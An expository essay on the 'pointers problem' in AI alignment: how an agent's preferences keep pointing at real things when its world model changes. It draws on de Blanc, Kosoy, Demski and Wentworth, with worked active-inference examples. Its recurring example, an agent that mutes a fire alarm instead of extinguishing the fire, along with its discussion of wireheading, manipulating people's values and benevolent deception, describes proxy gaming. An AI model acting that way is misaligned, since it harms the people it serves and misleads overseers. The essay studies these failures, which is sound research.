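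An agent whose utility depends only on what it perceives avoids the crisis, just as preferences over outcomes still apply when the hidden states change. De Blanc rejects this solution because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and because the agent might manipulate a reward signal.

His own method applies to discrete models like Bob's, with a transition matrix T for every action and a likelihood matrix A. The agent looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states to which φ sends it. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, goes the other way. A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model to simulate the other:

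φ⁻¹ T_old φ ≈ T_new

A_old φ ≈ A_new

The same conditions apply with the models swapped. De Blanc measures the mismatch in each condition by KL divergence and searches for the maps that minimize the sum.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best maps from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new second and fourth cells with the old second and third. They split the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, as most people would expect.

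This goal was easy to translate because the agent could see when it had reached it. By de Blanc's figures, if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, that cell would have a utility of 1 in the new model and the middle cell about 0.5. Perhaps the middle cell should have half the utility, or none. The method decides this by how well the two models predict each other, which has no obvious connection with what the agent or its designer cares about.

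The method also gives an answer when there is nothing to translate. Suppose an old model has two states that never change and always look the same, one with a happy ghost and one with an unhappy ghost. The new model has a single state and no ghosts. The best φ assigns probability 0.5 to each old state, so if a happy ghost is worth 1 and an unhappy one 0, the new state is worth 0.5. The only sign of trouble is that the smallest possible mismatch is 1.386 nats instead of zero. An agent could treat a large mismatch as a warning, but somebody would have to choose the threshold.

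De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and said he wanted to raise the question rather than settle it. Later that year, Hibbard suggested writing the utility function as a specification that the agent would match to objects in whatever model it learned. He acknowledged that this requires assumptions about the environment.

### Interpretations that come with each hypothesis

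In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy calls the question important but "not that novel", because it is so close to de Blanc's. The main differences she sees are that Wentworth uses causal graphs instead of POMDPs and translates from a person's model to an AI's instead of from an agent's old model to its new one. She thinks the post does little to show that causal graphs are better. Her main criticism is that Wentworth leaves out learning. A person has a prior over many possible models rather than one fixed model, and their utility has to make sense in all of them.

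She sketches a way to do this. The agent has a basic model with a set of states, a reward r for each state and only loosely specified dynamics. Each detailed hypothesis about the world has its own states and a map ι that respects the dynamics and interprets each of these states as a state of the basic model. The reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). The agent can then pursue rewards that depend on latent variables without knowing in advance which hypothesis is true.

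De Blanc's agent has to search for a translation after its model has changed, whereas Kosoy's has an interpretation for every hypothesis from the start. But Kosoy's agent can consider only worlds that fit its basic model, which never changes. If that model had states for happy and unhappy ghosts but none for the absence of ghosts, the agent would have to interpret every ghostless world as having happy or unhappy ghosts. So the difficulty now seems to be choosing a basic model that is general enough. Kosoy also leaves open how well such an agent could learn when several hypotheses predict the same observations.

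Kosoy agrees with Demski's suggestion that the AI should adopt the person's prior as well as their utility function, so that relying on it would be rational from the person's own point of view. But if the person already acts almost optimally given that prior, the AI seems to have no room to do better. Kosoy answers that the AI can have different sensors and actions, which can include a programmable computer.

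### Five related problems

Wentworth had borrowed the word "pointers" from earlier posts by Demski. In a follow-up, Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, tried to separate several problems that readers had been running together:

| Problem | What nobody yet knows how to provide |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | An account of what people would prefer if they could properly evaluate options that are too complex for them |
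| Compressed pointer | A small amount of information that would lead an AI to learn the rest of a person's values |
| Identifiability | Evidence that singles out one set of values among the many that fit |
| Ontology mismatch | A way to serve values that depend on variables missing from the AI's model |
| Wireheading and manipulation | A goal that doesn't give the AI a reason to change people's values so that they are easier to satisfy |

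Demski thinks that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimises it. He reads Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch, with some discussion of amplified values. The hidden genocide belongs under amplified values, since the person would object to it if they could take in the whole world.

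The problems can arise separately. For identifiability, Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that a person's behaviour is compatible with very different utility functions, even opposite ones, depending on how irrational one takes the person to be. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity, and an AI that shared the person's model exactly would still face it. An AI that had solved every other problem might still manipulate people if it remained uncertain about their values. Demski considers having the AI serve only a person's present values, so that it gains nothing by changing them later. The AI's goal would then change whenever the person's values did.

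### Who decides what counts as a good translation

Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A model with a hidden cause is simpler. With five symptoms, each present or absent, a full joint distribution needs 31 numbers, while a model with one two-valued hidden cause needs 11. A brain might use such a variable because it is convenient, and the person might then come to care about the variable.

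Suppose that an AI understands how the symptoms interact and has no variable for depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is cured, and adopting their cruder model would make it do worse. Wentworth treats this as a problem of translation. Demski objects that a good translation may not exist, and that the AI should then fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He proposes that people should judge the AI by whether, according to their own beliefs, its estimates track the thing they care about. This is different from agreeing with their estimates, which the AI could achieve by fooling them. For example, someone might trust a psychiatrist with an outstanding research record to recognise depression better than they could, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory.

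The proposal fits how people rely on experts. It also depends on people judging well whether the AI is trustworthy. Demski suggests that they could examine its design as well as its results. That would help, but an AI that can mislead them about depression might also be able to mislead them about itself.

The ghost example confused some readers, who saw no difficulty in ignoring the happiness of ghosts that don't exist, so Demski gives a harder version. Suppose people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, abandon everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They may not trust their first reaction, and may want help thinking it through. A commenter replied that most people's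 values don't depend on such a variable, and that somebody who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect their family. This is plausible for ghosts, but the depression example is harder to dismiss, because many ordinary concepts could turn out to be convenient summaries of something more complicated.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski writes that how to resolve a mismatch depends on the preferences of the agent whose values are at stake, so nobody should impose a method of translation from outside. In the corridor, for example, only the agent or its designer can say whether the middle cell deserves half the credit. Demski applies the same reasoning to beliefs. An AI that has a person's utility function exactly right can still make plans the person distrusts if it thinks the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't. He therefore wants the AI to learn the person's prior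 too, or rather the prior they would endorse on reflection, since human beliefs are often poor.

Wentworth answers that a general method for matching variables probably exists, partly because he expects different minds to arrive at many of the same abstractions. He wants the method to report an error rather than return a wrong answer when there is no match. He agrees that no way of handling these errors is obviously correct, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how common they would be.

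### Having a concept and pointing to it

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked in the same discussion why a sufficiently advanced AI wouldn't solve the problem by understanding English. It would know what people mean by their words, and even what they would mean if their concepts were more coherent. Wentworth replied that knowing what someone means is different from acting on it. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

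Ngo thought this changed the subject. Wentworth had defined the pointers problem as finding the variables that correspond to a person's concepts, but the button example was about getting the AI to care about those variables, which Ngo called the motivation problem. Ngo imagined somebody talking with an alien until they both understood human happiness in the same way. If the alien still didn't care about it, that would be a very different problem from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts.

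Wentworth answered that even if the AI has a variable that matches the concept, its designers still have to "find" it, by knowing which variable it is or having some other way to pick it out, before they can build a goal from it. So whether a matching concept exists is only part of the pointers problem. He also agreed that pointing is only part of alignment, since an AI might still fail to follow a correct specification. Ngo's distinction is still useful, because evidence that an AI has a concept isn't evidence that its goal refers to that concept.

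Another commenter questioned whether the AI would have the right concept in the first place. "Understanding what I mean" could mean that the AI's concept picks out the same things in the world as the person's, or that the AI is very good at predicting how the person will use and respond to words. An AI could do the second by modelling the person. For example, it could predict exactly when Ann would call her friend happy, including when the drug had fooled her.

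## Whether a preferred latent state keeps its referent

The pointers problem also arises for a discrete active inference agent. A designer who writes down the agent's preference distribution C needs to know what each entry stands for in the world.

An entry for an outcome stands for a sensor reading. The designer knows which sensor feeds which row of the likelihood matrix, and learning can't change that, even if it changes the agent's beliefs about what causes the reading. A preference over outcomes therefore has a clear referent, but it is seldom the one the designer wants. For example, someone who buys a fire alarm wants there to be no fire, and the alarm's silence is only a sign of that.

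A hidden state called "no fire" is connected to real fires only by the likelihoods that link it to observations and the transitions that link it to actions. A preference over states is therefore only as good as the match between this part of the model and the generative process. The match also has to hold for the actions the agent is considering, including ones it has never tried.

What a preference over trajectories refers to depends on the variables in the trajectories. A preference over sequences of readings refers to readings, while one over sequences of hidden states refers through the model. A preference over sequences of readings can still tie a reading more closely to its usual cause. For example, a designer could specify a preference for silence on ordinary nights and a sound whenever somebody presses the test button. A muted alarm would fail the test, although an agent that predicted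 the test could unmute the alarm just beforehand.

### A fire alarm with one learned variable

In the earlier fire alarm model, the agent with state preferences fought the fire because its designer had given it separate variables for the fire and the alarm. Suppose the agent instead learns a single variable with two values from the sounds alone. The designer inspects the result and names the values "loud" and "quiet", because the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Extinguishing leads to "quiet" with probability 0.8, and muting leads there with certainty. A quiet alarm has usually meant no fire, so the designer gives "quiet" a preferred probability of 0.95. In nats, the scores are:

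| | Extinguish | Mute |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of "quiet" | 0.8 | 1 |
| Risk over states | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| G with state preferences | 0.465 | 0.376 |

The agent with state preferences now mutes the alarm. Strengthening the preference makes the problem worse, as it did with the outcome preferences earlier. If the designer raises the preferred probability of "quiet" to 0.999, muting's advantage grows from 0.09 to 0.88 nats.

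The agent could make this choice even if its predictions were perfect. Suppose a muted alarm still chirps one time in ten because its battery is low, and each episode ends after one action. The model then gives every sound exactly the right probability. More data from such episodes would never favour a model with a variable for the fire, and the complexity penalty would count against one. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues write that minimising variational free energy "ensures that beliefs about hidden states closely match the true temperature" of a heat source. This is reasonable for a model that already has a variable for the temperature and roughly the right likelihoods, but for a model learned from scratch, low free energy shows only that the model explains the outcomes well without much complexity.

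### Relabelled, split and merged states

The simplest way for a state to lose its meaning is through relabelling. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) describes "label swapping", which means renaming the hidden classes without changing the distribution of the observations. A model with r states has r! labellings that fit equally well. The simulated Pong player, with its loop of 40 states, would have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ such labellings.

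The paper describes this as mostly harmless in practice, which is true for a statistician who names the classes after fitting them, but not if somebody wrote C before training. If the alarm agent relearned its model with "loud" and "quiet" exchanged and kept the old C, leaving the fire alone would score 0.376 and extinguishing it 2.23. The designer of a two-state model would soon notice and swap the entries back, but checking every entry could be a large job in a model with thousands of states.

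Structure learning, in which the agent also learns how many states its model should have, causes a less obvious problem. In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), the agent decides whether to add a hidden state by comparing the marginal likelihood of a new observation with and without it. If the muted alarm never chirps, the evidence will eventually support a third state, "dead", in which the alarm never sounds. Each silent step after muting is 1/0.9 times as probable under "dead" as under "quiet", a gain of 0.105 nats in log evidence. Thirty such steps favour the larger model by a factor of about 24, before any penalty for its extra parameters.

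C has no entry for "dead". If the agent divides the old preference for "quiet" equally between the two states that replace it, each gets 0.475. Muting then scores 0.744 and extinguishing 1.019, so the agent still mutes, by a larger margin than before. If somebody recognises "dead" as a muted alarm and gives it only 0.01, muting scores 4.61 and extinguishing 0.47, so the agent extinguishes instead. The agent's behaviour improved only after a person worked out what the new state was, although more data had already improved the model.

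Merging states, by contrast, can erase a preference between them. An agent that simplifies its model looks for states it can combine without predicting outcomes any worse. A stomach full of food and one full of water are candidates if they feel the same and have the same later effects. The designer may have preferred food by 0.7 to 0.1, but the merged state has only one entry, and no single value can express that preference.

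### Relearning one matrix while the other stays fixed

Suppose the designer names two states "fire" and "no fire", supplies the correct likelihoods for a working alarm, and lets the agent learn what its actions do. Whenever the agent mutes the alarm, it hears silence. Under the likelihood matrix, the alarm sounds when there is a fire, so the agent's best available explanation is that muting puts fires out. It learns the same transitions as the one-variable model, although the state it infers after muting is still labelled "no fire".

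If the designer instead fixes the transitions, including the fact that muting leaves a fire burning, and lets the agent learn the likelihoods, the agent mistakenly learns that fires are less likely to produce a sound. If the alarm was muted for half of the fires it learned from, its probability of a sound during a fire falls from 0.9 to 0.45. It becomes worse at detecting fires, but its preference is still about fires. With the same 0.95 preference, an agent that knows there is a fire scores extinguishing at 0.54 and muting at 3.68.

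Waldeck tested learning under a fixed preference for a goal state, but in both mazes the designer supplied either the likelihood or the transition matrix, which fixed what the states meant. In the maze with fog, the agents learned the likelihoods but already knew the transitions. In the second maze, they learned the transitions, but every location had its own observation. The good results therefore don't show that a goal state would keep its meaning if an agent learned both matrices together. The racetrack agents usually failed when they learned their whole model at once, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

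A designer who foresees every condition that matters, including ways of tampering with the sensors, can avoid these problems by building the whole model by hand, as in the original two-factor alarm. But Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that a modeller generally doesn't know the process that generates the data, so can't write down a set of candidate models that is sure to include it.

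### Variables that mix two things

A learned model can distinguish every situation the designer cares about and still lack a variable for the thing the designer wants to name. Suppose the alarm agent learns all four combinations of fire and muting, but encodes them with these two variables:

| | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, alarm working | 1 | 0 |
| No fire, alarm working | 0 | 0 |
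| Fire, alarm muted | 0 | 1 |
| No fire, alarm muted | 1 | 1 |

This model makes exactly the same predictions as one with separate variables for the fire and the alarm. As long as the alarm works, the first variable is 1 when there is a fire and 0 when there isn't. A designer who watched this variable during normal operation would reasonably name it "fire", give its value 0 a preferred probability of 0.95, and divide the preference equally across the second variable's values. But muting the alarm during a fire also sets the first variable to 0. Muting has a lower score than extinguishing (0.744 versus 1.158), so the agent mutes the alarm, even though its model correctly represents the fire as still burning.

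Deep learning versions make such mixtures harder to rule out, because nobody chooses the variables. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, trained a neural network to model two simulated environments and then attached preferences to its latent states. To see what the states represented, they reduced them to two dimensions, grouped them into clusters, and looked at a typical path through the environment for each cluster. This gives a rough idea of what the network has learned, but it covers only situations the agent has already met. In the example above, the label fails only in a situation that ordinary operation never produces.

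Wilson and colleagues recommend models in which each latent variable matches one meaningful feature of the environment. They also expect that as agents explore better, the people governing them will have to rely less on external constraints and more on adjusting prior preferences. These ideas are connected, because adjusting a preference is useful only if one knows what it refers to. This requirement is in tension with their remark that, for an agent's world model, "it is the model itself, not the correctness, that is important". An incorrect model can still count as a world model, but controlling an agent through its preferences requires the relevant part of the model to be correct.

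*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers name statistical factors and then imply that the factors exist in their own right. For Everitt, a latent variable never contains more than the observed variables and the specification of the model. If he is right, a state preference in a model learned from sounds can only be about sounds. That describes the one-variable alarm well but seems too strong as a general rule. A variable that tracked fires would also help to predict the readings of a heat detector installed later, whereas one that tracked only the alarm's loudness would stop helping to predict them once the alarm was muted. Checking whether a variable helps to predict a new sensor's readings, after unusual actions as well as ordinary ones, is therefore a better test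 of what it represents than reading its label.

### Learning the preferences as well

Designers can also let the agent learn C, from experts or from its own experience. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, used recordings of expert play in three simple control tasks. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations to predict an expert's likely next observation, and used that prediction as the agent's preference. In one task, a car has to drive away from its goal to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The agent learned little with a fixed preference for the goal but did well with the learned preference. Shin and colleagues caution that they tested only fairly simple environments and that learning was unstable.

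These preferences refer to observations, so they share the limits of other outcome preferences. Suppose an expert always extinguishes the fire when the alarm sounds. The alarm then sounds at the next step 26% of the time, and the agent learns a preference of 0.26 for a sound and 0.74 for silence. In the original two-factor model, extinguishing has zero risk over outcomes because it reproduces the expert's observations exactly, but its ambiguity gives it a score of 0.325. Muting scores lower, at 0.301, so the agent mutes the alarm, which the expert never did. The recordings contain only what the expert heard, not the expert's goal. More varied observations, such as heat and smoke, would help, and in the control tasks the observations already included what mattered.

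Sajid and colleagues also did without an expert. Their agents began with equal preferences for everything, and after each episode they increased their preference for whatever they had encountered. The researchers froze the world model before this learning began, so each preference stayed attached to the same latent state. In a small room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers attribute this partly to how quickly the agents built up experience of grey walls and how few kinds of state the room offered.

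The preference for walls has a fairly clear referent, but nobody chose that preference. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that, without a reward, the designer loses "the only clear communication channel" for controlling the agent. They advise against using the method where control matters, as in autonomous vehicles, unless people supervise the preferences.

### Sensors and experiments that separate states

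If one state stands for two situations, the agent may be able to tell them apart with another sensor or a well-chosen action. *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, by Friston and colleagues, describes agents that seek the outcomes most informative about which of several candidate models is correct. For the alarm, a good experiment is to mute it and then unmute it. If "quiet" tends to persist, the one-variable model predicts a sound with probability 0.1 after unmuting. A model with a separate variable for the fire predicts a sound with probability 0.9 if nobody has put the fire out. When the second model is true, one such test gives on average 1.76 nats of evidence for it, about as much as 17 silent steps give for adding the "dead" state.

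But the agent can run this comparison only if the model with a fire variable is among its candidates. It also has a reason to avoid the experiment, since unmuting would probably lead to the "loud" state, which it prefers to avoid. If no available sensor ever responds differently to food and water, no sequence of actions will distinguish them. Even when an experiment succeeds, somebody still has to decide how the old preference applies to the newly separated states, as with the "dead" alarm.

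### What identifiability theorems cover

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution of its observations determines its parameters. Hidden Markov models are like the discrete models here but without actions. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the joint distribution of three consecutive observations usually determines their transition matrix and the distribution of observations in every state, apart from the states' labels. This assumes that the joint distribution is known exactly, as it would be with unlimited data.

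*The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual conditions for these theorems. The transition matrix must have full rank, and no state's observation distribution may be a weighted combination of the others'. Later work requires only that the distributions differ from one another and that the chain visits all its states in the long run. A muted alarm gives the same silence with or without a fire, so even the weaker condition fails. The theorems therefore don't cover states with identical observation distributions, which were the main reason to put preferences on hidden states. The agent might still separate such states by their later effects, but showing this requires a different argument.

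States that produce similar observations are also a problem, because a model may predict observations very accurately while its states are badly wrong. Pham and colleagues study models in which each state produces observations scattered around its own centre, and they bound the error in the recovered states by the error in the predicted observations. If four centres form two well-separated pairs, halving the distance within each pair multiplies the bound on the error in the centres by 4. If all four lie close together, halving the distances between them multiplies the bound by 64.

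Recovery is slower when the fitted model has too many states: halving the bound on the error then takes about 16 times as much data, compared with about four times when the number of states is right. The larger model may split one true state into several fitted states, and the data may not determine their individual transition probabilities, so Pham and colleagues derive guarantees for the group instead. A designer could likewise attach preferences to groups of states, which would deal with splitting provided that somebody can tell which states belong together.

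### Natural latents

Even if two agents agree on every prediction, one agent's states may have no counterpart in the other's model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when an agent can be sure that its latent variable has one. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that they are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

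They prove that the first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if it is also redundant, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. They call a latent with both properties natural. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant portions are independent given the temperature.

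The proof is short. If X₁ and X₂ each determine a latent, then the latent is part of the information they share, and the other agent's mediator must contain it. Conversely, the second agent might use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ is a valid mediator, and a latent that X₁ doesn't determine would then fail to translate. Both results also hold approximately. If the conditions nearly hold, knowing one agent's latent leaves little uncertainty about the other's.

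In the alarm example, if "loud" and "quiet" are equally likely, a single reading, sound or silence, leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the state. Ten readings taken while the state stays the same leave about 0.002 nats. The loudness of the alarm is therefore very nearly a natural latent over two batches of ten readings, and any agent that explains the readings will have something that corresponds to it. The theorem guarantees a translation for "quiet" but not for "no fire". To get a natural latent for the fire, the designer needs observables that each reveal the fire, such as the heat in one room and the smoke in the next.

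Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist, and that two agents can use the theorem only for observables about which they make the same predictions. If an AI knows about the mute button and a homeowner doesn't, they will predict different things after someone presses it. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it. It might be sensible for a designer to attach preferences only to states that several independent sensors each reveal, though this excludes things like the name on the spacecraft plaque.

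### Inferring a person's model

No published work appears to apply the pointers problem to active inference by name. The closest is a 2024 paper in which Da Costa and colleagues propose aligning AI systems through structure learning. An AI would infer another agent's world model, which in active inference also contains that agent's preferences, and then act to satisfy them. They measure a person's well-being by the log-probability that the person's model assigns to the data they have.

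This definition makes the AI's goal depend on outcomes again, but now they are the person's outcomes. If quiet evenings are normal under a homeowner's model, muting the alarm keeps the homeowner's data probable until the smoke arrives. An AI that planned far enough ahead would foresee the smoke and have a reason to act, but it would have no such reason to care about harm the homeowner never sensed. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a benevolent agent might deceive people to improve their well-being, and compare this to white lies.

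They also acknowledge that the AI's estimate of a person's well-being depends on how it represents that person. They answer that structure learning will find the right representation, because it looks for the most accurate and least complex model. But earlier in the paper they say that several structures can have the same likelihood even with infinite data. The one-variable alarm shows that such structures can lead to different choices.

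They advise keeping beliefs about several structures in that situation instead of committing to one, and this could help a good deal. Suppose the alarm agent is unsure whether the one-variable or the two-factor model is right and averages the scores. It fights the fire as long as it gives the two-factor model a probability above about 3.4%, because muting scores far worse than extinguishing in that model and only slightly better in the other. The designer has to supply suitable preferences for both models, and the right model has to be among those the agent considers.

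Da Costa and colleagues suggest making that more likely by building in the core knowledge that human infants seem to have about objects, places, agents, numbers and other minds. A designer would then know what some of the variables mean from the start. This approach looks more promising for a preference about where a person is than for one about whether the person is happy, because the agent would still have to learn to represent happiness. Da Costa and colleagues say that no one has yet developed agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own.
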